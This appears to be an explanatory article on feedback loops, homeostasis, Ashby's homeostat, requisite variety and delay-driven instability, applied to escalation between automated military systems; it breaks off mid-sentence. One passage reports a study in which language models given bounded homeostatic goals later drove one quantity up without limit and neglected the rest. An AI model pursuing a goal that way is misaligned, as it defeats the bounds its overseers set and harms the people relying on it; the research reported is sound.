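# Feedback, homeostasis and runaway escalation between automated military systems

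## What feedback and homeostasis are

Feedback occurs when a system's output alters its own later input. For example, a furnace warms a room until the thermostat shuts the furnace off. This circuit of cause and effect is called a feedback loop. Engineers build feedback loops to hold an engine at a steady speed or a ship on course, and animals need them to stay alive. Physiologists use the term homeostasis for keeping vital variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a tolerable range despite disturbances. Feedback is the central idea of cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in machines and animals.

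Other loops do the opposite and enlarge a small disturbance, even when every part of the loop was built for control. An air-defence network might go to a higher alert whenever the other side's forces do, which makes sense on its own. But when two such networks face each other, each one's output becomes the other's input, and they form a larger loop that nobody designed. This matters most for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, because critics fear that they could produce a "flash war", an unintended escalation that moves faster than the people in charge can respond. Most of the terms needed to explain how control devices can cause such an escalation can be illustrated with an ordinary thermostat.

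### One trip around the loop

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C in winter. This is the set point, the value or range of values that the regulator maintains. A door blows open and the room cools to 18°C, which the thermostat's sensor registers. The difference between the reading and the set point, two degrees, is the error. The error triggers an action, in this case opening a fuel valve so that the furnace heats the room. The sensor then takes a new reading, say 19°C, and the next cycle begins with an error of one degree. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes this pattern as a circular causal loop, in which the effect of one action determines the next and each new action is meant to reduce the remaining error.

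The furnace takes some minutes to heat up and the warm air takes a few more to cross the room, so the thermostat always acts on slightly outdated information. The delay is the time between a change and the loop's response to it. The loop gain, which is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance, also matters. In the example the error went from two degrees to one, so the gain was one half.

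A system is in equilibrium if it stays as it is when nothing disturbs it. The room is in equilibrium when the furnace supplies exactly as much heat as the walls lose. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it, or at least stays near it, after being disturbed. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl are both in equilibrium, but only the first is stable.

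A thermostat's feedback loop has no person in it, but other loops can include one. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a railway signal tower. The signalman pulls a lever, but he cannot assume that the signal or switch has moved, because snow may have bent the signal's arm or ice may have frozen the switch. So each signal and switch sends its actual position back to the tower, and he acts on that information. Wiener called him a human link in the chain of feedback.

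A feedback loop does not need to carry much energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* explains that the circuit carries information, so a faint current in a thin wire is enough to control a furnace. Two armed forces can therefore form a loop even when only radar echoes pass between them.

### Correcting and amplifying feedback

In the thermostat, the feedback pushes against the deviation. Engineers call this correcting feedback "negative". The governor James Watt fitted to his steam engines works the same way. Two balls hang from rods on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage closes the steam valves. The balls drop and the valves open again when the engine slows.

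Amplifying feedback, which engineers call positive, enlarges a deviation by pushing further in the same direction. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or so the sound is painfully loud. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines positive feedback as a returned signal that has the same sign as the original input and adds to it. In negative feedback, it says, signals from the goal restrict an output that would otherwise overshoot.

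The terms "positive feedback" and "negative feedback" are easy to misread because in everyday speech positive feedback is praise. In *What is Homeostasis?*, a popular account, the earth scientist Kelvin Rodolfo warns that "negative" here just means opposite. It describes the direction of the effect, not whether the effect is good. Early radio engineers deliberately used positive feedback to strengthen weak signals, feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input. A thermostat uses negative feedback, but if its set point is badly chosen, it will reliably keep a room uncomfortable.

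The sign of the feedback, negative or positive, does not by itself determine whether a system is stable. Assuming that it does is a second misreading, and it causes more trouble than the first. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a controller checks a room's temperature once an hour and heats or cools the room by some multiple of the error. The room is 2° too cold. If the multiple is 1.5, the controller adds 3° and the room becomes 1° too warm. An hour later the controller removes 1.5°, and the room is 0.5° too cold. Each correction halves the error, so the room settles at the target temperature.

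If the multiple rises to 2.5, the controller adds 5°, making the room 3° too warm, and then removes 7.5°, making it 4.5° too cold. The gain is now 1.5, so the swings keep growing until the furnace reaches its limit or a pipe bursts. The system is unstable even though every action pushes against the current error.

Amplifying feedback does not always lead to a runaway. Suppose that a rise of one degree causes a system to generate an extra half degree, which generates an extra quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the original disturbance doubles. The gain, *g*, is the ratio of each increase to the one before it, which here is ½. When *g* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original disturbance, so a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

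Delay can make a correcting loop increase the error, because a correction that arrives after the error has reversed pushes the wrong way. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further on the other side, so its swings keep widening. The machine lacks damping, which is anything that makes successive swings smaller. The researchers noted that negative feedback without enough damping becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, so the sign of a loop can depend on how fast the disturbance oscillates.

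### Body temperature, and where the correction gives out

Physiologists had been studying correcting loops for decades before engineers and doctors shared a word for them. In the mid-nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard described the "internal environment", the fluid that surrounds the body's cells, and how the body regulates it while conditions outside change. The American physiologist Walter Cannon named this regulation "homeostasis" in 1926 by the usual dating (Rodolfo says 1930), and his book *The Wisdom of the Body* followed in 1932. The Greek roots mean "similar" and "standing still", and "similar" is accurate because most of the regulated variables vary within a range.

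The body tolerates only a narrow range of internal temperatures. Wiener observed that a change of half a degree centigrade is generally a sign of illness, and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely consistent with life. Several feedback loops correct deviations. When the body warms up, small blood vessels in the skin widen and bring hot blood to the surface, and sweat cools the skin as it evaporates. In the cold, the vessels narrow, sweating decreases, and shivering muscles burn fuel to make heat.

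When an infection causes an ordinary fever, the feedback loop still works normally, but the body has raised its set point. A patient at 38°C can shiver under blankets because that temperature is still below the new set point.

In an extreme fever, at about 107°F (a little under 42°C), the correcting systems stop and the skin turns hot and dry, according to Rodolfo. The heat speeds up the body's chemistry, which releases more heat and raises the temperature further. This runaway ends in death unless something interrupts it. The figure comes from an earth scientist's answer in a magazine, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a clinical threshold, although it is close to Wiener's five degrees.

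The correcting and amplifying loops both run all the time. Warmth speeds up chemistry at 99°F as well as at 107°F, but at 99°F sweating removes more heat than the chemistry adds. An observer who watched only healthy people would always see the temperature return to normal, and might never suspect that the amplifying loop existed. A long record of steadiness is good evidence of how a system handles disturbances like those it has already met, but much weaker evidence of how it handles larger ones.

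### From physiology to anti-aircraft guns

Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and colleague of Cannon's, linked Cannon's physiology to engineering. In the years before and during the Second World War, he ran a monthly dinner at Harvard Medical School where scientists from several fields criticized each other's papers, and Wiener attended regularly. The war then led Wiener to a problem in which feedback was unavoidable. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) opens with the letter of 20 September 1940 in which Wiener, with Britain under air attack, offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research.

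A gunner had to aim ahead of a bomber, because it flew at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed and the shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive. Pilots fly straight when they can, because it gets them out of danger soonest, so the gunner could extend the plane's course in a straight line. But Wiener pointed out that pilots fly straight only until the first shell bursts, and then start to dodge.

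Wiener thought the dodging might be partly predictable. A pilot who turns too sharply loses consciousness or tears the plane apart, the controls take time to act, and a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. So Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a predictor that would record a plane's recent movements, work out their statistical pattern and project it forward. They soon found that the better the predictor followed a smooth path, the more easily a small irregularity set it oscillating and the longer the oscillation lasted.

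Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor failed as a weapon. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison recounts that officials who saw it found its forecasts uncanny, but that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, when the guns needed up to 20. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says that the project was not a success. Wiener was less harsh, saying that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, but that the government put the underlying methods to other uses.

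Wiener's way of looking at the problem survived. He could not question the enemy pilot, so he treated pilot and plane together as one self-correcting machine, known only by its movements. The gunner on his own side also lagged between deciding and turning the gun, and Wiener analysed him in the same way. In Najafi and Galison's account, pilot and gunner became two feedback devices within a single system. In present terms they were coupled, meaning that the behaviour of one changed the behaviour of the other. The shell bursts altered the flight path, and the flight path altered the aim. The duel already had two controllers, each responding to the other's output, but it did not escalate, because a swerving plane does not cause the gun to fire a bigger shell.

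The 1943 paper grew out of this work and argued that purposeful behaviour, in an animal or a machine, is behaviour controlled by its own error. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because however orderly its movement, it does not steer towards a final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished actions that run without feedback. Feedback cannot guide an action that ends before the feedback arrives. When a snake strikes at a frog, for example, the strike is probably over before a nerve signal could travel from eye to brain to muscle, so the snake cannot adjust it to the frog's movements.

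The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition of purpose covered nearly everything, including a brick that falls on a passer-by. He may have been right about the word, but a torpedo steers by its error whether or not that counts as a purpose.

The theory passed one informal test. If human movement relies on corrective feedback, damage to the loop should sometimes produce the overshoot that engineers see in machines. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any known disorder made patients overshoot when reaching for a pencil and swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors often find after injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The resemblance alone proves little about the cerebellum, but Wiener and Bigelow had predicted a real symptom from engineering.

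Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* gave the field its name, from the Greek word for steersman, which is also the source of "governor" by way of Latin. Wiener compared the body's inner workings to a collection of thermostats, governors and chemical controls adequate for a large chemical plant. He added that homeostatic loops tend to be slow, since many of their messages travel by hormone or by the slower nerve fibres. That is usually fast enough, because few of the changes they correct do serious damage within a fraction of a second. Wiener left the details to physiologists, while the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a homeostatic machine.

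## How Ashby's homeostat kept itself stable

Ashby finished the machine on 16 March 1948 at Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester, and called it the homeostat. Its only function was to bring four magnets back to the centre after something had pushed them away. Many devices can correct a disturbance like this if they are connected properly, but a thermostat wired the wrong way round keeps heating a room that is already too hot. The homeostat could recover from that kind of mistake because it changed its own connections until they worked.

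Ashby and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the homeostat in their spare time over about three months, according to ashby.info's *Biography*, which Ashby's daughter Jill wrote. They used four surplus bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. Alan Turing had advised Ashby in 1946 to simulate the idea on a computer instead. The press liked the machine, and TIME's *Science* section reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed. Ashby presented it in 1952 at the Macy conference, a meeting of leading cyberneticians. According to an account quoted on ashby.info, the audience doubted that random, undirected changes could explain something as complicated as learning. Ashby's own figures for how long a random search takes give that doubt some support.

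### Four magnets and four switches

Each unit was a box with a pivoting magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the wire picked up a voltage that depended on where the magnet pointed. The unit turned this voltage into an output current, which was zero when the magnet was central and grew as the magnet moved away. The current ran through coils in the other three units and pushed their magnets. As those magnets moved, their currents changed and pushed back on the first magnet.

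Every connection had a direction and a strength. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the distances of the four magnets from their centres, the push on the first magnet was roughly

*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃ + *a*₄*x*₄

where each *a* is the setting of one connection and can be positive or negative. The other three magnets had similar sums with settings of their own. With some settings, all four magnets moved to the centre and resisted any attempt to displace them. With others they ran away, swinging outwards faster and faster. The simplest case is one unit connected only to itself, where the push is just *ax*, so that a negative *a* gives correcting feedback and a positive *a* gives amplifying feedback.

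Each unit's settings were on a rotary switch with 25 positions, which Ashby filled with values from a published table of random numbers. While a unit's magnet stayed within about 45° of its centre, the switch did not move. If the magnet went further, a relay closed and the switch stepped to its next position, then stepped again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within that range. The switch went through its positions in order, so only the values were random. With 25 settings in each of four units, the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible wirings.

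In one experiment Ashby connected only two of the units. Unit 1 pushed unit 2 through a connection that he controlled by hand, and unit 2 pushed unit 1 through the automatic switch. At first the pair was stable. When he pushed one magnet aside, the other responded and both returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection he controlled, and each magnet's movement drove the other further out in a runaway. When unit 1's magnet passed its limit, the switch stepped to a new position, which happened to make the pair stable again, and both magnets returned to the centre.

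The recorded traces showed that an upward movement of magnet 2 had pushed magnet 1 up before the reversal but pushed it down afterwards. Ashby had flipped one of the two signs in the loop, and the switch had moved to a position that flipped the other, so the loop as a whole corrected deviations again. When he reversed his connection a second time, the switch changed three times before the magnets settled.

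### The loop that changes the rules

The homeostat had a fast feedback loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, magnets and currents acted on each other continuously under the existing settings. In the slow loop, relays and switches replaced those settings only when the fast loop failed.

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Unlike an ordinary stable system, which returns to equilibrium under fixed rules, it changes its rules when they fail to keep it in bounds. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, it comes to rest only when it has found a behaviour that holds the critical variable within the desired limits. Ashby gave the example of an autopilot connected the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft. After a small disturbance, an ordinary autopilot connected this way would keep increasing the roll. A homeostat would also increase the roll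 at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other connections until it found one that brought the aircraft level. From then on, it would fly like any other autopilot.

The limits that set off the slow loop stand for limits on the variables that matter most to an animal's survival. In Ashby's example, cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called variables "essential" if they are closely tied to survival and to each other, so that a large change in one soon brings large changes in the rest. An animal survives as long as none of its essential variables leaves its limits. The slow loop is useful only if it starts before an essential variable reaches a lethal value, so the limit that triggers a change must lie some way inside the lethal limit.

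Ashby thought that animals learn in roughly this way. He cited an experiment in which a rat stood on an electrified grid and could stop the shocks only by pressing a pedal. It jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press the pedal, and after about ten trials it went straight there. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, reports that Wiener thought ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". The idea is appealing because the homeostat's behaviour looked purposeful although no part of it represented a plan. Unlike the rat, however, the homeostat did not improve with practice. After it had adapted to one situation and then to a second, it had to start from the beginning when the first situation returned.

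The new settings also suited the conditions that held during the search. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, searched, and settled. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the settings it had found depended on the fibre.

### What the search costs

Trying all 390,625 wirings one after another, at two or three seconds each, would take between nine and fourteen days. The homeostat usually settled much sooner because a fair share of its settings were stable. Ashby calculated how much longer the search would take if a single setting had to be stable in several environments. Suppose a setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and the machine takes about a second to find a stable one. If the chances are independent, only one setting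 in 10ᴺ will be stable in all of *N* different environments. Finding one for three environments would take about a minute and a half, which might be tolerable, but finding one for twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

Adding units has a similar effect. Ashby judged that a homeostat with as many parts as a brain, and every part connected to every other, would have no practical chance of settling. His solution was to loosen the connections so that parts could adapt separately without upsetting the rest. A learner driver, for example, steers towards the pavement when trying to change gear, but with practice can change gear without affecting the steering. Ashby later returned to the question of size with Mark Gardner, in a study of large networks.

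Trying settings faster helps only up to a point. A switch that steps before the magnets have had time to return will discard a good setting, but waiting too long leaves a bad one in place while the damage grows. The right pace therefore depends on how long the system takes to show whether a change has worked.

The search also works only if the system survives its failures. When a trial failed on the homeostat, a magnet swung too far for a few seconds. Ashby imagined connecting the machine to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away permanently if they reached one particular position. The homeostat would have no warning as it approached that position and would move into it. He noted that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps work and why people who poison vermin make the first dose lethal.

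The need to learn by trial and error is the most serious limit on applying this idea to opposing military systems. Two forces might well use trial and error to learn which patrols the other side tolerates, because a mistake there usually ends in a protest, but they cannot safely use it to learn which ambiguous radar signals justify launching a missile.

### Requisite variety

A regulator also needs enough different responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator responds to that row by selecting a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In one of his exercises, a car's back wheels are skidding, and the driver should steer towards the side to which the tail is sliding.

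| Disturbance | Driver steers left | Driver steers right |
|---|---|---|
| Tail slides left | Car straightens | Car spins |
| Tail slides right | Car spins | Car straightens |

A driver who can steer both ways can straighten a skidding car. If the steering jams so that it turns only to the left, even a skilled driver can correct skids in only one direction.

Ashby generalized this into a theorem. Suppose that any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, as each column in the table does. Then with *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, even the best regulator leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With eight disturbances and two responses it leaves at least four, when the aim was to have one. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

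*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Eight possible disturbances amount to 3 bits of variety and two possible responses to 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four possible outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety".

The law also implies that the amount of information that can pass through a regulator limits how much variety it can counter. Another exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has a general facing an army of ten divisions. He has ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. If the enemy's movements contain more than 360,000 bits of variety a day, he cannot counter all of them through those orders, however clever he is.

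A human being may be unable to supervise a fast machine. A supervisor who can only approve or veto has two responses, and a weapon system may meet thousands of situations in the time it takes to read one message. The regulator in Ashby's game also chooses after the row is known, but a supervisor who hears of an engagement after the weapon has fired can no longer affect that engagement.

However, the theorem holds only under its condition. Ashby gave a second version for cases in which one response leads to the same outcome for several disturbances, so the regulator needs correspondingly less variety. For example, if stopping is safe in all eight situations, a stop button can deal with all eight using one response. But stopping may not be safe for a ship with missiles coming towards it.

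A supervisor can also leave the regulating to the machine. Ashby added a controller to his scheme, who chooses the target and lets the regulator reach it. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. A commander who fixes in advance where a weapon may operate and what it may attack has the controller's role. This arrangement works only as well as the machine regulates, and the commander still has to foresee which limits will matter.

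Ashby was clear that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table, so no new invention can overturn it, but it also contains no information about any actual operator or weapon. To apply it, someone must first count the disturbances and the useful responses. Enough variety is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a driver who can steer both ways may still steer the wrong way.

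### What a regulator leaves unprotected

A regulator protects only the variables it measures. Most animals spit out strychnine because it tastes intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also cited the case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. She had broken an arm as a baby without complaint, and her mother sometimes smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. She seemed otherwise healthy, but she lacked the signal that should have changed her behaviour.

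Holding one variable steady usually means moving others. A searchlight that follows an aircraft keeps its angle to the aircraft at zero by swinging through a wide range of angles to the ground. The swinging does a searchlight no harm, but in a body the variable that moves may also be important. After heavy bleeding, the body narrows many blood vessels to keep blood pressure up. This protects the brain and heart for a while, but if it goes on too long, the kidneys and gut can fail for lack of blood.

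The same can happen between two armed forces. An air-defence commander who wants to keep the risk to his own batteries low may order them to fire earlier, which raises the risk to everyone else. The homeostat's four units had compatible targets, since every magnet could be central at once, but rivals often have no state that satisfies them all.

Some physiologists think the picture of a body correcting its errors is too simple. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed the term allostasis, meaning stability through change. They argued that the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts it beforehand, moving the set points as conditions change. For example, the body begins to release insulin at the taste of food, before any sugar from the meal has reached the blood. Someone defending homeostasis can reply that anticipation is another way of keeping essential variables in range,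 and that Ashby's 1956 scheme already had room for it, because his regulator receives information about the disturbance directly and can act before an essential variable has moved. The disagreement is partly about words, but whether a system waits for an error or acts on a forecast matters in practice, because acting on a wrong forecast disturbs a variable that was in range.

Larger systems may have no regulator at all. Wiener attacked the belief that free competition is homeostatic, with selfish bargaining leading to stable prices and the common good. He saw the market as a game of the kind studied by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had worked out how perfectly intelligent and ruthless players would act. Their theory often gives a definite line of play for two players, but Wiener wrote that when there are many, they form coalitions that usually collapse in betrayal. Even if the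 players tire of this and agree to live in peace, he argued, the largest reward goes to whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment. He concluded that "there is no homeostasis whatever" and cited as evidence the business cycle, the alternation of dictatorship and revolution, and the wars that everyone loses.

This argument is theoretical, with a few examples, and Wiener admitted that von Neumann's perfectly clever and ruthless player is an abstraction. It gives a good reason not to assume that competition steadies itself, but it does not prove that markets never correct anything. When a shortage raises prices and brings in new suppliers, that is an ordinary correcting loop. Wiener also made an exception for small, closely knit communities, which he thought had a considerable measure of homeostasis. If a villager keeps taking advantage of his neighbours, their disapproval acts as feedback,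 pressing on him until he stops or leaves. In a large society, wealth, privacy and control of the newspapers and radio cut this feedback loop by shielding the powerful from that pressure.

### Target ranges and maximisation

A homeostatic reward is highest at a target and falls on both sides of it, so beyond the target more is worse. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough, and too much water can kill it. If a system is instead rewarded for maximising the water it collects, another litre is always an improvement. A system with a homeostatic reward has a reason to stop at the target. It also has a reason to look after several things in turn, because once its water is in range, its effort is best spent on whatever is still out of range.

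Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can act on goals of this kind. The models played simple games over many steps. At each step they received a short text with the current state and their rewards, and in the homeostatic games the reward fell if they overshot the target. In one game they had to hold a single quantity steady, and in another they had to hold several. In a third they had to use a resource sustainably, and in a fourth they had to balance open-ended goals with diminishing returns. The models often played well at first, but in the games with several quantities or goals, some later began to increase one without limit and neglect the rest. Their context window, the text that a model can take into account at once, was still far from full when this happened, so running out of room does not explain it.

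The games were far simpler than any real task and had nothing to do with weapons, and developers have released several generations of models since. Still, the failure casts some doubt on the idea that a bounded goal will make a system safe, because the reward in the homeostatic games was bounded and the models could read it at every step.

Even a system that keeps to a target range may accumulate more than it seems to need. If it tries to be as certain as possible of staying in range, it can always become a little safer by adding reserves. A target range also doesn't prevent escalation when each side defines its range by the other's strength. Suppose two countries each want forces just 10 per cent larger than their rival's. Each has a modest, finite target at any moment, but no pair of forces can satisfy both, so each time one side builds up to its target, it raises the other's.

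## How gain and delay make a correcting loop unstable

A correcting loop can become unstable even when its target is within reach and every correction responds to a real error. Nineteenth-century engineers saw this in steam engines, where some governors made the engine repeatedly speed up and slow down instead of holding a steady speed, a fault engineers call hunting. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides. That year, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of governors.

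### Maxwell's dancing governor

Maxwell's *On Governors* lists four things that a small disturbance in an engine's speed can do: grow steadily, die away steadily, oscillate with growing swings, or oscillate with shrinking swings. A governor is acceptable only if the disturbance dies away, with or without oscillation. Maxwell wrote that inventors tended to overlook the oscillations because they thought only about how they meant the machine to act.

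Maxwell distinguished true governors from moderators, and he classed Watt's device as a moderator. A moderator adds resistance in proportion to the excess speed. If the load drops, the engine settles slightly above its old speed, because the extra resistance exists only while there is some excess. A true governor keeps tightening a brake while the engine runs too fast and loosening it while the engine runs too slowly, so the brake stops moving only when the engine is at exactly the right speed.

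This accuracy comes with a tendency to hunt, or swing above and below the normal speed. When the speed falls back to normal, the brake is at its tightest, so the engine keeps slowing down. The brake then loosens while the engine runs too slowly, and it is at its loosest when the speed returns to normal. The correction is late because it takes time to build up and wear off, even though no part of the machine pauses before acting.

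The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor whose power he could adjust. As he made it regulate more and more rapidly, it eventually began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell's remedy was to hang a weight in a thick liquid, whose drag opposes fast movements and hardly affects slow ones. He calculated that the swings of Jenkin's governor die away if

(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

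Here *M* and *B* are the inertia of the engine and of the governor, *F* is the force on the governor for each unit of excess speed, *G* is the braking force for each unit of governor movement, and *Y* is the drag of the liquid. A stronger brake raises *G* and can violate the condition, while a thicker liquid raises *Y* and restores it. Maxwell could not find the complete condition for more complicated machines. Edward Routh found the general rule in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895.

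### A late correction, step by step

The same thing happens in a loop simple enough to work out by hand. A controller corrects a room's temperature at regular steps, but the thermometer reading it uses is *d* steps old. At each step it removes *k* times the old error:

next error = present error − *k* × (error *d* steps ago)

Engineers call *k* the controller's gain, which is different from the loop gain. With no delay, each trip around the loop multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks if *k* is between 0 and 2.

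Suppose *k* is 0.8 and the room is at its target until a sudden disturbance makes it 10° too warm. Negative numbers in the table mean the room is too cold.

| Step | No delay | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
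| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With no delay, the controller removes 8° immediately, and the error is almost gone after two steps. With a delay of one step, it does nothing at step 1, because its reading was taken before the disturbance. At step 2 it removes 8°, which leaves the room 2° too warm. But at step 3 it uses the reading of 10° from step 1, so it removes another 8° and makes the room 6° too cold. The room then swings between warm and cold, less widely each time.

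With a delay of two steps, each correction suits the room as it was two steps earlier. The controller removes 8° three times before any reading shows an improvement, which leaves the room 14° too cold. The swings keep growing, and by step 15 the room is 32° too cold.

How large *k* can safely be depends on the delay. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the exact rule, which he credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The error dies away if *k* is above 0 and below

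2 cos(*d*π / (2*d* + 1))

and otherwise it does not. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, and about 0.62 with a delay of two. With a delay of ten steps it is about 0.15, so even a controller with very old information can be stable if it reacts weakly enough.

The limit for a one-step delay can be checked by assuming that the error multiplies by a factor λ at each step. The rule then requires λ² = λ − *k*. When *k* is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers, which means the error swings back and forth. The product of the solutions is *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √*k* at every step. This factor is about 0.89 at *k* = 0.8, so the swings fade, but at *k* = 1 it is 1 and they continue for ever at the same size.

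### When the correction is continuous

Many controllers act all the time instead of in steps. In the continuous version of the example, the controller reduces the error at a rate equal to its gain times the error as it stood one delay ago. Bertram, in *Delay-Differential Equations*, derives the condition for stability:

gain × delay < π/2 ≈ 1.57

The gain is now a rate, such as 5 per second, so multiplying it by the delay gives a pure number. Frank (2018) plots a loop with a gain of 5 in *Control Theory Tutorial*. With no delay, the loop moves smoothly to its target. With a delay of 0.25, the product is 1.25, and the loop swings for a while before it settles. With a delay of 0.33, the product is 1.65, just over the limit, and the swings grow.

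At the limit, the swings stay the same size and each cycle lasts four times the delay, so the controller is a quarter of a cycle behind. As the room cools through its target temperature, the controller is responding to a reading taken when the room was warmest, so it cools at full strength. When the room is coldest, the controller is responding to a reading taken when the room was at its target, so it does nothing.

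Delays of this kind also occur in the body. Some people who sleep at high altitude alternate between a few deep breaths and a few shallow ones through the night, a pattern called periodic breathing. The brain stem adjusts breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but with a delay. Bertram describes a model from 2000 in which steady breathing becomes unstable when this reflex is too strong for its delay. When researchers took the measurements the model requires from patients, those with periodic breathing fell on the unstable side of the model's boundary, as predicted. Their cycles lasted about 1.2 minutes, which implies a delay of 18 to 30 seconds. That delay is inferred from the model, but the boundary between patients with and without periodic breathing is a reasonable test of the explanation.

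Some loops are stable whatever the delay. *Pantograph Difference Equations* (2026) treats loops in which the next deviation is λ times the present one plus δ times an older one. If the absolute values of λ and δ add to less than 1, the deviation dies away however old the information is, as long as new information eventually arrives. The controller in the table cannot meet this condition, because an uncorrected deviation in that room stays the same, so λ is 1. But if half of any deviation faded by itself at each step, the loop would be stable at any delay for any correction strength below one half.

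### Nyquist's test and stability margins

In 1932 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a stability test that works for much more complicated loops, provided they are linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. Engineers using the test imagine cutting the loop at one point, feeding in a steady wave of a single frequency, and comparing it with the wave that comes back around. The size of the returning wave divided by the size of the original is the loop gain at that frequency. The returning wave is also late by some fraction of a cycle, and engineers express this phase lag in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle.

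A correcting loop inverts the wave because it subtracts. If the wave is also half a cycle late, the delay inverts it again, so the correction pushes in the same direction as the error. If the returning wave is as large as the original at that frequency, it can continue without any outside disturbance.

Nyquist plotted the gain and lag at every frequency as a single curve. The critical point is where the gain is 1 and the lag is 180°. If every part of the loop is stable on its own, the closed loop is stable as long as the curve does not go around that point. If some part is unstable, as in several modern fighter aircraft, the curve has to circle the point a specific number of times for the closed loop to be stable.

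The distance between the curve and the critical point shows how much error the design can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. If the loop gain is 0.5 at the frequency where the lag is 180°, the gain margin is 2. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop could tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1. Machine Design's *A Refresher Course in Control Theory* shows how to read off the phase margin for an electric motor whose loop gain falls to 1 at about 60 cycles a second. A phase margin of 45° in such a loop is an eighth of a cycle, so an extra delay of about two thousandths of a second would use it up.

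Frank's loop with a gain of 5 and a delay of 0.25 has a phase margin of about 18° and a gain margin of about 1.26. It is stable, but it swings several times before it settles, and a slightly slower sensor would make it unstable. Frank recommends a large margin because it usually protects a system against things its designer left out, such as unknown delays.

### Suppressing one disturbance enlarges another

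Even a stable loop makes some disturbances worse. Take the controller in the table with a one-step delay and *k* = 0.8, and suppose that the weather alone would warm and cool the room by 1° either way. If the weather takes 60 steps to complete a cycle, the controller cuts the swing to about 0.13°. If the cycle takes six steps, the late corrections add to the effect of the weather, and the room swings by 5°, which is more than it would with the controller switched off.

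Hendrik Bode, who also worked at Bell Laboratories, found a law that limits how far any design can avoid this. Let *S* be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of a given frequency, so that 0.5 means that feedback halves it and 2 means that feedback doubles it. If everything in the loop is stable on its own, and no part responds to arbitrarily high frequencies, then

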